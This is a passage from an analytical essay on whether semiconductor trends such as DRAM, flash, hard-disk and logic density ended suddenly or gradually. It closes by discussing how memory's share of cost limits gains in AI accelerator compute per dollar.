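| *The pace of progress, 4 years later* | Not stated | Recent years | 0.07 | 2-fold |
| Li and colleagues, Dayo and colleagues | Cost per bit | From about 2010 | About 0 | None |

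The density figures suggest that DRAM slowed gradually. Before 1998, shrinking alone contributed 0.23 a year to density growth, and layouts added to that. Density then grew at 0.21 a year in the prototypes and at 0.13 to 0.17 in the most recent nodes. This decline took about 25 years and many product generations.

Patel and colleagues' estimate that density doubled from 2014 to 2024 is the main evidence for a sudden drop. It is hard to reconcile with the newer figures, in which density more than doubled in about six years over the three steps from 1z to 1c. Both sets of figures could be right if density barely grew on the nodes before 1z. But then growth would have collapsed and recovered, and it only counts as a drop in pace if the lower rate lasts. SemiAnalysis' *Moore's Law is Dead for DRAM and that is Great for SemiCap* makes a weaker claim, that density had not doubled in five years.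 That allows for almost fourfold growth in a decade, close to the GDDR7 result.

Sources disagree about when DRAM slowed as much as about how much it slowed. Veedrac put the slowdown at around 2010. Patel and colleagues imply three different dates. They say that Moore's law ended for DRAM more than a decade before 2024, that memory had fallen well behind logic by the turn of the century, and that density stagnated on the nodes below 20 nanometres, which arrived in the second half of the 2010s. In Adrian's data, the largest capacity of a prototype chip grew only eightfold from 1995 to 2014, so capacity had slowed long before 2010. A sudden break should be easier to date than this, though some of the disagreement comes from the use of different measures.

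On present evidence, growth in DRAM density slowed greatly but did not stop, and probably slowed without a sharp break. This conclusion is tentative because nobody in this dispute has published the comparison that would settle it, which would follow one kind of DRAM from one manufacturer and date each node by when it entered volume production. If the conclusion holds, DRAM is a poor example of a trend that ended suddenly, although Veedrac was right to look to the capacitor for the cause of the slowdown.

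A gradual slowdown in DRAM would fit the hypothesis about hidden reserves. Engineers needed a taller capacitor for each step, and taller capacitors were harder to make. They had no unused resource that was easy to exploit and ran out in a single generation. But the shape of the DRAM trend is uncertain, so it doesn't strongly support the hypothesis.

### Why prices mislead

Veedrac's original description of a sudden break around 2010 fits prices better than density. Li and colleagues describe costs as stagnant for 15 years, and Dayo and colleagues say they have been flat for over a decade. The two papers share five authors, so these reports are not independent. Li and colleagues' graph relies on a page that the research group AI Impacts published in 2020, so it is weak evidence about the last five of those 15 years.

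Patel and colleagues give conflicting price figures. They write that the price per bit fell by a factor of ten in the previous decade, and that a fall of this size used to take five years. The growth rate therefore halved, from 0.46 to 0.23. But they also say that the price of 16-gigabit chips was around $3 per gigabyte when they appeared eight years earlier, rose to nearly $5, and had recently returned to around $3, which would mean no net fall over those eight years.

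The choice of dates might explain some of the conflict, since DRAM prices swing widely. Buyers can't easily substitute for DRAM, and manufacturers need years to build a factory. When demand exceeds supply, the price rises far above the cost of production, and when new factories open, it can fall just as sharply. A price series therefore reflects both the cost of making a bit and the balance of supply and demand.

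Slow technical progress makes these swings matter more. At the old rate of 0.46 a year, falling costs would offset a doubling of the price in a year and a half. This would take 4.6 years at 0.15 a year and ten years at 0.07. If density doubles over a decade and costs fall in step, a shortage that doubles the price in the final year would hide all that progress.

The industry has also become more concentrated. Patel and colleagues report that more than 20 companies made DRAM in the mid-1990s, and the ten largest had 80% of the market. The top three now have more than 95%. They attribute this to the cost of factories and price swings that only large companies survive. With so few suppliers, one company's decision to delay a factory or change what it makes affects the whole market.

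These price swings make it hard to judge how quickly the trend changed. Farmer and Lafond estimate a typical yearly shock of 0.38 for DRAM costs, which implies a standard error of about 0.10 for a growth rate measured over 15 years. A fall from 0.45 to zero would stand out over that period. But over three years the standard error is 0.22, so we could hardly tell from prices alone whether the change took one product generation or several.

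The memory shortage of 2026 is a current example. *Intel Finally Admitted What Everybody Should Already Know* (femisapien, 2026) reports that Nish Neelalojanan, a senior director at Intel, called the price of DDR5 "out of control" at that year's Computex trade fair. Intel has reason to complain because it sells processors for computers that need this memory, but Neelalojanan also admitted being unable to predict the market.

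Demand from AI probably contributes to the shortage in two ways. AI developers buy large amounts of memory, and many of their processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. The connections running through the stack take up so much room that each HBM chip is about twice as large as a DDR chip of the same capacity. Moving a wafer from DDR to HBM therefore removes about two bits of DDR from the market for every bit of HBM it adds, and more once failed stacks are counted.

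The high DRAM prices of 2026 could speed up the technology's progress, even though they might look like a reversal on a long-term price graph. Ahmad and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that high prices encourage manufacturers to introduce denser nodes, which produce more bits from the same factory. This is another sign that cost strongly influences how fast DRAM still improves, since an expensive step can become worthwhile when customers pay more.

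### The 4F² cell

The present DRAM cell layout has little room left to shrink. Engineers describe a layout by its area in units of F², where F is the half-pitch, the width of one line or one gap in the pattern. DRAM used an 8F² cell until 2007 and has used a 6F² cell since. A single-layer cell can't be smaller than 4F², because it needs one line and one gap in each direction, which makes it at least 2F by 2F.

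In 2025 Patel and colleagues reported SK Hynix's view that the 6F² cell would work for only one more node, 1d. The contact area between the capacitor and the transistor shrinks with the square of the cell's dimensions. A contact that is too small or slightly out of place makes a poor connection, and one that is too large touches the neighbouring cell. The wires and contacts also gain resistance as they shrink, which slows the cell and weakens the signal that reaches the sense amplifier. These problems add to those of the taller capacitor.

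In a 4F² cell, the transistor is vertical. The current runs straight down from the capacitor through the transistor to a bitline buried underneath, whereas in today's cell it follows a U-shaped path. The shorter path has less resistance, and the buried bitline no longer takes up room that the capacitor's contact needs.

Moving from 6F² to 4F² reduces the cell's area by at most a third. *The Memory Wall* gives the theoretical gain in density as 30%, but a third less area means 50% more cells. At the recent pace of 0.13 to 0.17 a year, a 50% gain equals about two and a half to three years of progress. The actual gain may be smaller because the chip also contains circuits outside the cells.

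Samsung has found a way to save some of that other area. At a conference in early 2026, it presented a 16-gigabit chip with 4F² cells on one wafer and the supporting circuits on another, bonded face to face. Ahmad and colleagues report that the sense amplifiers and wordline drivers take up 2.7% of the area instead of 17%, because most of them fit beneath the cells. If those are shares of the whole chip, this saving alone would raise density by about 17%. Samsung did not publish the chip's density, so outsiders cannot check how much of the theoretical gain it achieved.

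The capacitor problem remains in the new layout. Each capacitor has a third less room, so by the earlier formula its aspect ratio would have to rise by half to keep the same capacitance. Designers could avoid this by making the bitlines a third shorter, because a 4.3 fF capacitor on a 20 fF bitline gives the same signal as a 6.5 fF capacitor on a 30 fF bitline. Shorter bitlines require more sense amplifiers, but these add less to the chip's area when they sit under the cells. Putting the circuits there may therefore be as useful as the smaller cell.

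Several obstacles remain. The upright transistor and the buried bitline are tall and narrow, so they are difficult to etch and fill. The transistor's channel also has no direct connection to the silicon below, and stray charge can collect in it. Samsung says this "floating-body effect" increases leakage, so the cell holds its charge for less time. Bonding the wafers is also hard because a DRAM chip needs about ten times as many connections between wafers as flash memory does. Samsung reduced the number of connections by reorganising the wordline drivers and the lines that select columns.

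None of this has yet led to mass production by the three leading manufacturers. The Component Club's *Samsung Breaks the 10nm DRAM Barrier* (2026), from a trade website, presents Samsung's 4F² design as breaking a long-standing barrier, though 10 nanometres is only a node name. TechInsights' *The 4F² Breakthrough* (2026) more cautiously describes manufacturers' plans as converging on the upright transistor and wafer bonding. Ahmad and colleagues expect such chips towards the end of the decade, in the generation after 1d at the earliest.

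The Chinese manufacturer CXMT demonstrated 4F² cells on an 18-nanometre process in late 2023, probably more because it was struggling than because it was ahead technically. Patel and colleagues note that CXMT's rivals could still shrink the older cell and had no need to risk a new one, while CXMT, under export restrictions, seems to have had trouble reducing F.

### 3D DRAM

Once DRAM reaches 4F², a manufacturer can fit more cells into a given area only by reducing F or adding layers. 3D DRAM would add layers by building many levels of cells in a single chip, as manufacturers already do with flash memory. HBM instead stacks finished chips, each of which costs about as much to make as the last, so it puts more memory next to a processor without lowering the cost per bit. Li and colleagues add that the complexity and cost of packaging may limit HBM stacks to about 20 chips.

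In most designs for 3D DRAM, the capacitor lies on its side. Manufacturers can then increase density by adding layers instead of narrowing the capacitor, but each cell takes up far more area within its layer. Li and colleagues estimate that 3D DRAM needs at least 64 layers to match the density of today's chips.

A rough calculation gives a similar number. With an F of 14 nanometres, a 6F² cell covers 1,176 square nanometres, and 64 cells cover about 75,000 square nanometres. A capacitor 1,000 nanometres long, lying in a strip 75 nanometres wide, takes up the same area. Shorter capacitors would take up less area, but they would hold less charge unless they were thicker or had a better insulator.

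Above 64 layers, density would rise in proportion to the number of layers, so a chip with 128 would be twice as dense as today's and one with 256 would be four times as dense. These layer counts seem plausible because the latest flash chip from SanDisk and Kioxia has 332, though a flash cell, unlike a DRAM cell, doesn't need a capacitor. Returning to 100-fold growth over a decade would take 6,400 layers, unless each cell also became smaller.

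In a retrospective, Veedrac describes 3D DRAM as having a much more aggressive trend of its own and regards the plan to adopt it as increasingly strong. That may prove right for density, but there is little evidence either way on cost, which matters more to most buyers. Dayo and colleagues say the cost of 3D DRAM is unknown. Adding a layer lowers the cost per bit only if it increases the wafer's cost by a smaller percentage than it increases the number of working bits.

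Patel and colleagues judged in 2025 that a few nodes of 4F² DRAM would probably come before 3D DRAM. If the first 4F² chips go on sale around 2028 and three nodes follow at the usual interval, 3D DRAM would arrive between about 2033 and 2035. Chinese manufacturers could produce it sooner. They have a strong incentive to develop it because it depends less on the advanced lithography machines they can't buy.

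## Other trends that ended, and predicted endings that did not come

Flash memory has already moved from one layer of cells to many, as DRAM makers plan to do. Flash, hard disks and the newest logic chips provide a test of Veedrac's claim outside the cases that inspired it.

### Planar flash

Flash memory keeps its data without power, so phones and solid-state drives use it. In the traditional cell, an isolated piece of silicon called a floating gate sits inside a transistor. Electrons trapped on the floating gate change the voltage at which the transistor turns on, and the chip reads the cell by detecting that change. Storing one bit takes two distinguishable levels of charge, and storing three bits takes eight.

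The cells originally lay side by side in a single layer, a design called planar or 2D NAND. *3D NAND* (Jones, 2016) reports that Samsung's version shrank from 120 nanometres in 2003 to 16 in 2014. If cell area fell with the square of those figures, density grew at 0.37 a year. Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Next For NAND?* quotes Micron's estimate that cells became about 100 times smaller in a decade, a rate of 0.46 a year.

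The shrinking then almost stopped. All the main manufacturers had chips of 15 or 16 nanometres on the market by 2015, according to eeNews Europe's *TechInsights*. TechInsights (2019) said the next planar generation would probably be 13 or 14 nanometres. That is growth of about 0.05 a year, and imec describes planar scaling as saturated at about 15 nanometres.

The main cause was physical. A cell of the 30-nanometre generation held just under 100 electrons. If that number falls in proportion to the area, a 15-nanometre cell holds about 25, however precisely it is manufactured. With eight levels of charge, only three or four electrons separate one level from the next, and the cell has to keep them in place for years. Neighbouring cells also interfere with each other more as the gaps between them narrow.

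Wafer costs were rising at the same time. A cost model on SemiWiki shows them increasing from 35 nanometres onwards, although the cost per cell kept falling until the 16-nanometre node. By 16 nanometres, the steps for making fine patterns accounted for nearly two thirds of the cost of processing a wafer, according to Jones.

Analysts had expected planar flash to shrink further. Evertiq published roadmaps in 2014 that showed it reaching 10 to 12 nanometres by 2017, and Choe (2015) expected the last node to be 10 or 9 nanometres. A 12-nanometre cell was probably physically possible, but manufacturers had something better to build. Samsung introduced a chip with stacked layers, or 3D NAND, in 2014, and *3D NAND Technology* (Yoon, 2015) put the industry's general move in the first half of 2016. A good substitute can make an ending more sudden. Without 3D NAND, manufacturers might have spent years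 making small, expensive improvements to the planar cell, and its ending would have looked gradual.

Stacking let manufacturers make the cells larger again. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017) reports a bit cell of 84 by 84 nanometres in a 40-layer chip. A planar cell with a 15-nanometre half-pitch measures about 30 by 30. A larger cell can hold more electrons, so the problem that stopped planar scaling became much less severe.

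Density growth may have slowed a little for flash as a whole, but much less than it did for the planar cell. Fontana and his colleagues at IBM give densities of 200 gigabits per square inch (Gb/in²) in 2008 and 2,000 in 2016. That is growth of 0.29 a year, and the rate was the same in the last three of those years. In 2026 Ahmad and colleagues reported a 332-layer chip from SanDisk and Kioxia with 37.6 gigabits per square millimetre, or about 24,000 Gb/in². That chip stores four bits per cell and implies growth of 0.25 a year since 2016. The version with three bits per cell implies 0.22.

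The shrinking of the planar flash cell counts as a halt, with some slowing beforehand. Between 2008 and 2014, when nearly all flash was planar, density grew at 0.30 a year. Some of that growth came from storing more bits per cell, so shrinking alone must have contributed less than 0.30.

This history partly supports the hidden-reserve hypothesis. The electrons in each cell were a reserve that a graph of density did not show. But patterning costs had also been rising for several generations before the halt, and under the hypothesis, such a visible rise should have made the ending gradual.

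Stacking also has limits. The factory has to etch holes through the whole stack, and deep, narrow holes are as difficult to etch in flash as in DRAM. Micron made the etching easier by building 64 layers as two stacks of 32, and then 96 as two stacks of 48, according to Fudzilla. The 332-layer chip has three such stacks. Each additional stack means another round of processing, and Fontana and colleagues warned that extra layers reduce the cost per bit only if the factory processes them together. Prices may already have reflected rising costs by 2016. The price of flash per gigabyte fell at 0.34 a year from 2008 to 2013 but at only 0.22 over the next three years, while density kept growing at the same pace.

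### Hard disks

A hard disk stores bits in a magnetic film on a spinning platter. The film consists of grains, each magnetised in one of two directions, and a patch of grains stores one bit. The grains do not line up with the edges of the patch, so a bit needs many of them to give a clear signal. Smaller bits therefore need smaller grains.

But heat can flip a small grain. The average time before this happens is

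τ = τ₀ × e^(KV/k_BT),

where V is the grain's volume, K is the energy per unit of volume that holds its magnetisation in place, k_BT is the thermal energy and τ₀ is about a nanosecond. If KV is 40 times the thermal energy, the grain stays put for about seven years. With half the volume, it lasts half a second. The size at which grains lose their stability is the superparamagnetic limit.

A material with a larger K would keep smaller grains stable, but writing to it requires a stronger magnetic field. Lantz (2024), in *The Future of Tape*, says that disks have reached the limit of what known materials for write heads can produce. He gives these rates for the density of disks on sale:

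| Period | Increase per year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1998 | 55% | 0.44 |
| 1998–2002 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 2003–2009 | 39% | 0.33 |
| 2009–2018 | 7.6% | 0.07 |
| 2018–2023 | 2.6% | 0.03 |

Lantz works for IBM, which sells competing tape systems, but the disk maker Seagate gives a similar figure. Trantham (2024) says the capacity of a conventional platter took nine years to double, a growth rate of 0.08 a year.

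In Fontana and colleagues' yearly figures, density grew by 0.33 in the year to 2009, by an average of 0.17 a year over the next two years, and by 0.08 a year from 2011 to 2016. Growth therefore slowed to about a quarter of its former pace in roughly three years. If a product generation lasts one to two years, that was fast enough to count as a drop in pace.

This verdict depends on the starting point. Measured from the boom around 2000, the decline looks gradual, because growth slowed in steps over more than 20 years. But the boom was unusual, since density had grown by only about 25% a year in the two decades after 1971, according to the Computer History Museum. *The future of magnetic data storage technology*, a 2000 paper by the IBM researchers Thompson and Best, attributed part of the later acceleration to a new kind of read head and fiercer competition.

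Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives* reports that conventional recording had nearly reached its limit in 2023, at about 1,200 Gb/in². Disks passed half that density in about 2010, just as growth was slowing. Sandberg and colleagues' intermediate curve likewise stays exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. A single match could be luck, but it shows that a hardware trend can behave this way.

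Manufacturers first responded by adding platters. Lantz says that conventional drives had room for only about five. Helium causes less turbulence than air, so filling drives with it allowed thinner platters, and designs have since reached 11. That is little more than one doubling, and there is effectively no space for more platters.

The longer-term answer was heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR). A laser heats a tiny spot to more than 400 °C just before the head writes to it, as heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+* explains. The heat makes the spot easier to rewrite, so manufacturers can use a material that would otherwise be too hard to write to. Engineers at RCA described the principle in a 1954 patent application. Seagate began working on HAMR in the late 1990s, showed a prototype in 2012 and supplied samples to selected customers in 2022.

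*Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham, March 2026) reported more than 15 months of volume shipments. A platter now holds 4 terabytes (TB), up from 2.4 in 2023, so growth has recovered to about 0.17 a year, half the pace of 2003 to 2009. Seagate plans to have customers testing 5 TB platters by the end of 2027 and has reached 8 TB in the laboratory, according to the Russian news report *Seagate расписала производство жёстких дисков на 2028 год* (2026). The physical limit was real but applied to only one way of writing bits, and the industry took about 15 years to bring another to market in volume.

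### Logic density since 2020

Apple's M1 processor, made on TSMC's N5 node in 2020, had about 134 million transistors per square millimetre. Five years later, Veedrac found that the densest chips had only about 35% more. At the old pace of one doubling every 2.5 years, density would have quadrupled. The continuous growth rate fell from 0.28 to 0.06 a year.

Veedrac was reluctant to call this a break because the M1 was above the trend line and chips on TSMC's N2 had not yet come out. Density had often been below the line just before a new node. But N2 isn't dense enough to close the gap. The old pace implied about 540 million transistors per square millimetre by late 2025, and TechInsights estimated 313 million for N2's densest logic. N2 could be back on trend only if the M1 had been about 70% above the trend line, and whole chips are less dense than their densest logic.

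SRAM explains part of the slowdown, but logic has slowed too. MediaTek's comparison of N5 with N2, in which logic area fell by 40%, implies growth of about 0.10 a year. The size of the slowdown depends on which earlier growth rate is used. TSMC advertised N5's logic as 1.84 times as dense as the previous node's, which would be 0.31 a year. But Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, cite an Angstronomics analysis that puts the real gain at about 1.52 times, or 0.21 a year. By that estimate, logic had already slowed by 2020, and its growth rate has since fallen by about half, rather than the two thirds implied by TSMC's figure.

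The IRDS's delay of the 8-nanometre half-pitch from 2028 to 2033 also points to a slowdown. In 2021 that step was seven years away, and four years later, when Veedrac reported the new date, it was about eight years away. But tighter spacing is only one way to increase density. On present evidence, logic scaling is slowing gradually, and nobody can yet tell what rate it will settle at.

### Whether transistors still get cheaper

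Patel and Ahmad estimated that an N3E wafer cost about 35% more than an N5 wafer. They concluded that Moore's law had ended in economic terms.

In Patel and Ahmad's figures, whether N3E gave more transistors per dollar depends on the chip's design. In the densest layout of a test processor, N3E fitted 56% more transistors into the same area, so each dollar bought about 16% more (1.56/1.35). They call this the weakest improvement from a major node in more than 50 years. For a typical chip with 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, density rose by only 30%, so each dollar bought about 4% fewer transistors.

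Whether transistors on a typical chip became cheaper from N5 to N3E depends heavily on the price of a wafer. If N3E wafers cost 25% more than N5 wafers, instead of the estimated 35%, transistors became slightly cheaper. The 35% estimate draws partly on industry rumours, and Patel and Ahmad reject another rumour that put the price much higher.

Designers can also make only the logic on the expensive N3 node, leave the SRAM and analogue circuits on an older node, and join the separate chips in one package. This brings the saving closer to the best case, though packaging adds cost. But a new node has higher fixed costs for design and for the masks that carry the patterns, so a company has to sell more chips before it saves anything.

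If the fall in cost per transistor has ended, manufacturing difficulty was a large part of the cause. Patel and Ahmad say the original N3 needed about 25 layers of EUV lithography, almost twice as many as N5, and had trouble with yield. Better or cheaper machines would ease both problems. Such an ending would count against the view that physical constraints stop hardware trends, although the extra layers are needed because the dimensions are so small.

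### False alarms and false hopes

Experts have often predicted the end of trends that then continued. The analyst Jim Handy recalls in Semiconductor Engineering that an industry roadmap once listed 90 nanometres as the last node for DRAM, which later reached 16 nanometres. Those node names imply about a 30-fold increase in density, though node names exaggerate the improvement.

Warnings about transistors were already an industry joke around 2000, according to an article from that time that Veedrac quoted in 2021. The problems it described were real, and engineers needed new inventions to solve them. Performance suffered, but transistor density still rose about 300-fold over the next two decades.

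Hard disks had the longest run of predicted limits that proved wrong. Thompson and Best list three predicted maximum densities, of 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch, and call such predictions "dismal failures". By 2000 the best drives had nearly 100 times the highest of these densities. Frey and Sun note that the projected limit rose exponentially.

These failures support Veedrac's advice to be wary of new alarms, but forecasters have also been too optimistic, and a forecaster who remembers only the false alarms will trust extrapolated trends too much. Eddy's *Video, Audio Storage Requirements to Boost Hard Drive Density* (2012) reported that the analysis firm IHS expected disk density to grow by 19% a year until 2016, but it grew by 8%. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) describes an industry forecast of 30% a year, yet Seagate's drives had reached only 44 TB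 by 2026. Planar flash never reached 10 nanometres.

### Why some alarms came true

Thompson and Best observed that the failed predictions for disks had all been based on perceived engineering limits, while their own warning was based mainly on the thermal stability of grains. They expected trouble within five years and fundamental problems within ten, after which growth would slow rather than end abruptly. Growth slowed about nine years after their warning.

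Predictions with a physical basis could still fail, though. A chart in *Hard Drive Directions*, by Seagate's Anderson (2009), marks an earlier limit, named after the researcher Stanley Charap, as "broken". Thompson and Best calculated that simply shrinking everything would make grains unstable at about 40 Gb/in². Disks easily passed that density because engineers changed the design, which the calculation had assumed would stay fixed.

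Thompson and Best did better because they estimated how much each possible change could add. Harder magnetic materials, squarer bits and stronger error correction would raise the limit to between 100 and 200 Gb/in². Magnetising the film at right angles to its surface, known as perpendicular recording, might multiply that by two to four. Together these give 200 to 800 Gb/in², and growth slowed when disks were at about 500 to 750 Gb/in². By then forecasts agreed on roughly the right limit. The IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording* put the limit of perpendicular recording near 1,000 Gb/in².

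They also described a way to gain another factor of ten by defining each grain individually, but it has still not reached the market. Anyone estimating the limit therefore has to distinguish changes that are ready from those that are only possible. High-κ insulators were ready soon after silicon dioxide became too thin, and Samsung had introduced 3D NAND before planar flash reached its limit. HAMR was not ready in 2009, even though Anderson's chart already showed it as the successor to perpendicular recording.

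Cost can delay a successor technology as much as physics can. In Lantz's summary, Western Digital's view was that HAMR "probably will never be cost competitive". Western Digital has since changed its position and, in *The HAMR Future*, presents the technology as the way to drives of 100 TB or more.

A warning that a trend will end therefore seems worth taking seriously when the calculated limit already accounts for known design changes and no technology that could exceed it has reached customers. A company's roadmap is weak evidence that a successor is ready. In 2009, this test would have predicted a slowdown for hard disks. In 2015, it would have predicted the end of the planar cell but continued growth for flash.

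The test was drawn from the same cases it explains, so its success with them is weak evidence. It also can't explain the false alarm about 90-nanometre DRAM, because Handy does not give the roadmap's reasoning. SRAM will provide a fairer trial. Stacked transistors have not reached customers, so the test predicts that SRAM's standstill will continue until they or another new design do.

### Objections to generalising

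Five of the trends have clearly broken: clock speed, SRAM, DRAM, planar flash and hard disks. Four of the five broke suddenly, if hard disks count. Even if they were a random sample of hardware trends, the true share of sudden endings could be anywhere from 28% to more than 99%, at the 95% confidence level. But even a share of one quarter would be enough reason for a forecaster to allow for a sudden ending. Engineers also understand why each of these trends broke, which a simple count doesn't reflect.

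The cases are not independent either. Clock speed and SRAM both suffered when voltages stopped falling, and the memory cells all became harder to make reliable as they came to depend on fewer atoms or electrons. Hard disks use different materials, but thermal energy sets their limit too. The five cases may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. The shared physics is a reason to expect a similar ending for another silicon component, but it gives little guidance about power supplies or the construction of data centres.

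People may also remember these trends because they ended dramatically, while trends that faded go unmentioned. The best defence against this bias is a list compiled for another purpose. Fontana and colleagues compared four storage media with Moore's law from 2008 to 2016. Hard disks slowed, flash kept its pace, and tape grew by about 21% a year with no sign of slowing. The density of Blu-ray discs barely changed, which the researchers link to both the wavelength of light and a limited market. The hard disk slowdown, the only break in this small sample, was fairly sudden. But the sample also includes a stagnant technology that seldom comes up in arguments about how trends end, so the objection about memory is at least partly right.

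The most damaging objection is that someone can choose the measure after seeing the result. Planar flash halted if measured by cell size, but flash density has no clear break. Clock speed stopped rising while processor performance kept almost half its growth rate, and extra platters softened the slowdown in disks. Forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing the measure their forecast needs before looking at how it ended. Veedrac did this in 2021 by choosing the density of whole chips, which has slowed without a clear break so far. Sudden endings therefore seem common in single components and much rarer in what those components deliver together.

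The table compares the trends, with growth rates per year.

| Trend | Pace before | Pace after | Length of the change | Main limit | What took over | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | | | | | | Halt |
| SRAM cell | | | | | | Halt, but only just |
| DRAM density | | | | | | Probably a gradual slowdown |
| Planar flash cell | 0.37–0.46 | 0.05 or less | One or two generations | Physical, with rising cost | Stacked layers | Halt |
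| Flash density | 0.29 | 0.22–0.25 | No clear break | Etching and cost, in future | Still growing | No ending yet |
| Hard-disk density | 0.33 | 0.07, then 0.03 | About three years | Physical | More platters, then HAMR | Drop in pace, partly reversed since 2023 |
| Density of whole logic chips | 0.28 | 0.06 | Still under way | Mixed | Separate chips in one package | Slowing, too early to classify |

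## What a halt in one component does to forecasts of AI compute

SRAM stopped shrinking around 2020 and DRAM is improving more slowly than it used to, but AI chips have kept improving quickly. How long this can last depends partly on how much of a chip's cost goes to the parts that have stalled.

### From a halt to a gradual slowdown

Suppose a share s of a product's cost goes to a component that has stopped getting cheaper, while everything else becomes k times cheaper. The product then costs s + (1 − s)/k of what it did, so a dollar buys

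1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

times as much. However large k gets, this can never exceed 1/s. Programmers know the same formula as Amdahl's law, where s is the share of a program's running time that nobody can speed up.

| Share of cost that has stalled | Rest improves 2-fold | Rest improves 4-fold | Rest improves 16-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.82 | 3.08 | 6.40 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 2 |
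| 60% | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.67 |

The formula also shows how quickly the whole slows down. If the other parts improve at a rate g, the whole improves at g × (1 − s(t)), where s(t) is the stalled component's current share. That share rises as everything else gets cheaper, and working it out gives

1 − s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(g(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the time at which the component makes up half the cost. This is the damping function of the logistic curve. A hard cap on one part therefore makes the whole slow down along an ordinary S-curve.

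When one component stops improving, the product's progress slows gradually only if that component is still a small share of the product's cost. If every component has been improving 16-fold a decade and one that makes up a tenth of the cost stops, the product's rate of improvement falls by only a tenth at first and takes almost 16 years to fall by nine tenths. If the component makes up half the cost, the rate halves immediately and then keeps falling.

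### How much of an AI chip is memory

AI developers mostly use accelerators, processors designed for the large matrix multiplications in AI models. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell accelerators keep a model's weights in HBM, which costs at least three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DDR5. In 2024 Patel and colleagues estimated that HBM made up about 50% or more of the H100's manufacturing cost and about 60% or more of Blackwell's. If HBM stopped getting cheaper, computing per dollar of manufacturing cost could rise at most about 2-fold from the H100 and 1.7-fold from Blackwell, even if everything else cost nothing.

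The research organisation Epoch AI finds a similar pattern across the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. HBM's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, which lowers the ceiling to 1.6. The 2025 share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if every uncertain cost were at its least favourable extreme.

Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* reports an estimated cost of $38,902 to make one Superchip in Nvidia's 2026 generation, Vera Rubin. Each Superchip has two AI processors and one general-purpose processor. Memory accounts for $24,297 of the cost, or 62%, but that includes 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a type of memory used in phones, whereas Epoch AI counts only HBM.

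Memory makes up a smaller share of the cost of a whole data centre than of Epoch AI's component costs, which leave out networking, cooling and buildings, but that share is rising too. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that memory accounted for about 8% of the largest cloud companies' spending in 2023 and 2024 and will account for 30% in 2026. With those shares, the ceiling would fall from 12.5 to 3.3. Much of the increase comes from the memory shortage, so the share may fall again when new factories open.

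These ceilings assume that memory never gets cheaper, which is probably too pessimistic. If HBM costs halved over a decade while everything else improved 16-fold, a chip for which memory is 63% of the cost would improve 3-fold instead of 1.5-fold.

AI chips also sell for far more than they cost to make. According to Epoch AI's sales data, buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, while the components cost about $52 billion. The two totals don't cover exactly the same chips, but they suggest that HBM was only about a sixth of what buyers paid. Much of the rest was the chip designers' margin. Competition could reduce that margin, giving buyers a one-time gain in computing per dollar without technical progress. If designers instead keep the same percentage markup, the ceiling of 1.6 applies to buyers as well.

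### Why accelerators kept improving

According to the same sales data, the computing performance that an average dollar bought rose 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. This is more than the twofold ceiling for the H100 because performance here means peak operations per second. A chip can reach a higher peak without more memory, although it may then spend more of its time waiting for data.

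Epoch AI's hardware data show where some of the extra arithmetic came from. The table gives trillions of operations per second for Nvidia's main data-centre chips. The 16-bit figures are for tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices, except for the P100, which had none.

| Chip | Year | 32-bit, general circuits | 16-bit, tensor cores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 9.3 | 19 (general circuits) | 2 |
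| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 120 | 8 |
| A100 | 2020 | 20 | 310 | 16 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 15 |
| B200 | 2024 | 62 | 2,200 | 35 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 31 |

Tensor cores made 16-bit arithmetic about six times faster in a single generation. Designers have since given them more of the chip, but this can't continue once they fill nearly all the space available for arithmetic. Growth in 32-bit performance has nearly halted since the H100 because the general-purpose circuits have hardly improved. This was mostly Nvidia's choice, since AI developers no longer need much 32-bit arithmetic.

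Lower precision has also helped. Shorter numbers take up less memory, and the circuits that multiply them are smaller and use less energy. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that 16-bit and 8-bit formats, combined with tensor cores, could be about ten times faster than 32-bit arithmetic. The newest chips also support 4-bit numbers. Designers can halve that length only twice more, to a single bit, and models may lose too much accuracy before then. Epoch AI's measure of performance per dollar multiplies operations by the number of bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long would not count as a gain. The 2.5-fold gain therefore came mostly from other sources.

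Part of the B200's performance gain over the H100 came from using more silicon. A Blackwell processor like the B200 has two chips, each nearly as large as a lithography machine can print, while the H100 has one. Each of the B200's chips performs 1,100 trillion 16-bit operations per second, only 11% more than the H100. Logic chips are only about 14% of an accelerator's component cost, so doubling them adds about 14% to the total, before any extra packaging or memory.

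Nvidia can repeat this, but with less benefit each time. A second doubling would add about 25% to the cost, and a third 39%, because logic would make up a growing share of it. More silicon also needs more power and cooling.

Designers have added memory too. The H200 of 2024 has the same 16-bit performance as the H100, but more and faster HBM. The added memory matters most for inference, which means running a finished model. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor must read all the weights in use from memory for each one. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, says that a processor serving few users performs only one or two operations for each byte it loads, though its circuits could perform two or three hundred. Serving many users together helps because the processor can then produce a token for each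 of them from one reading of the weights.

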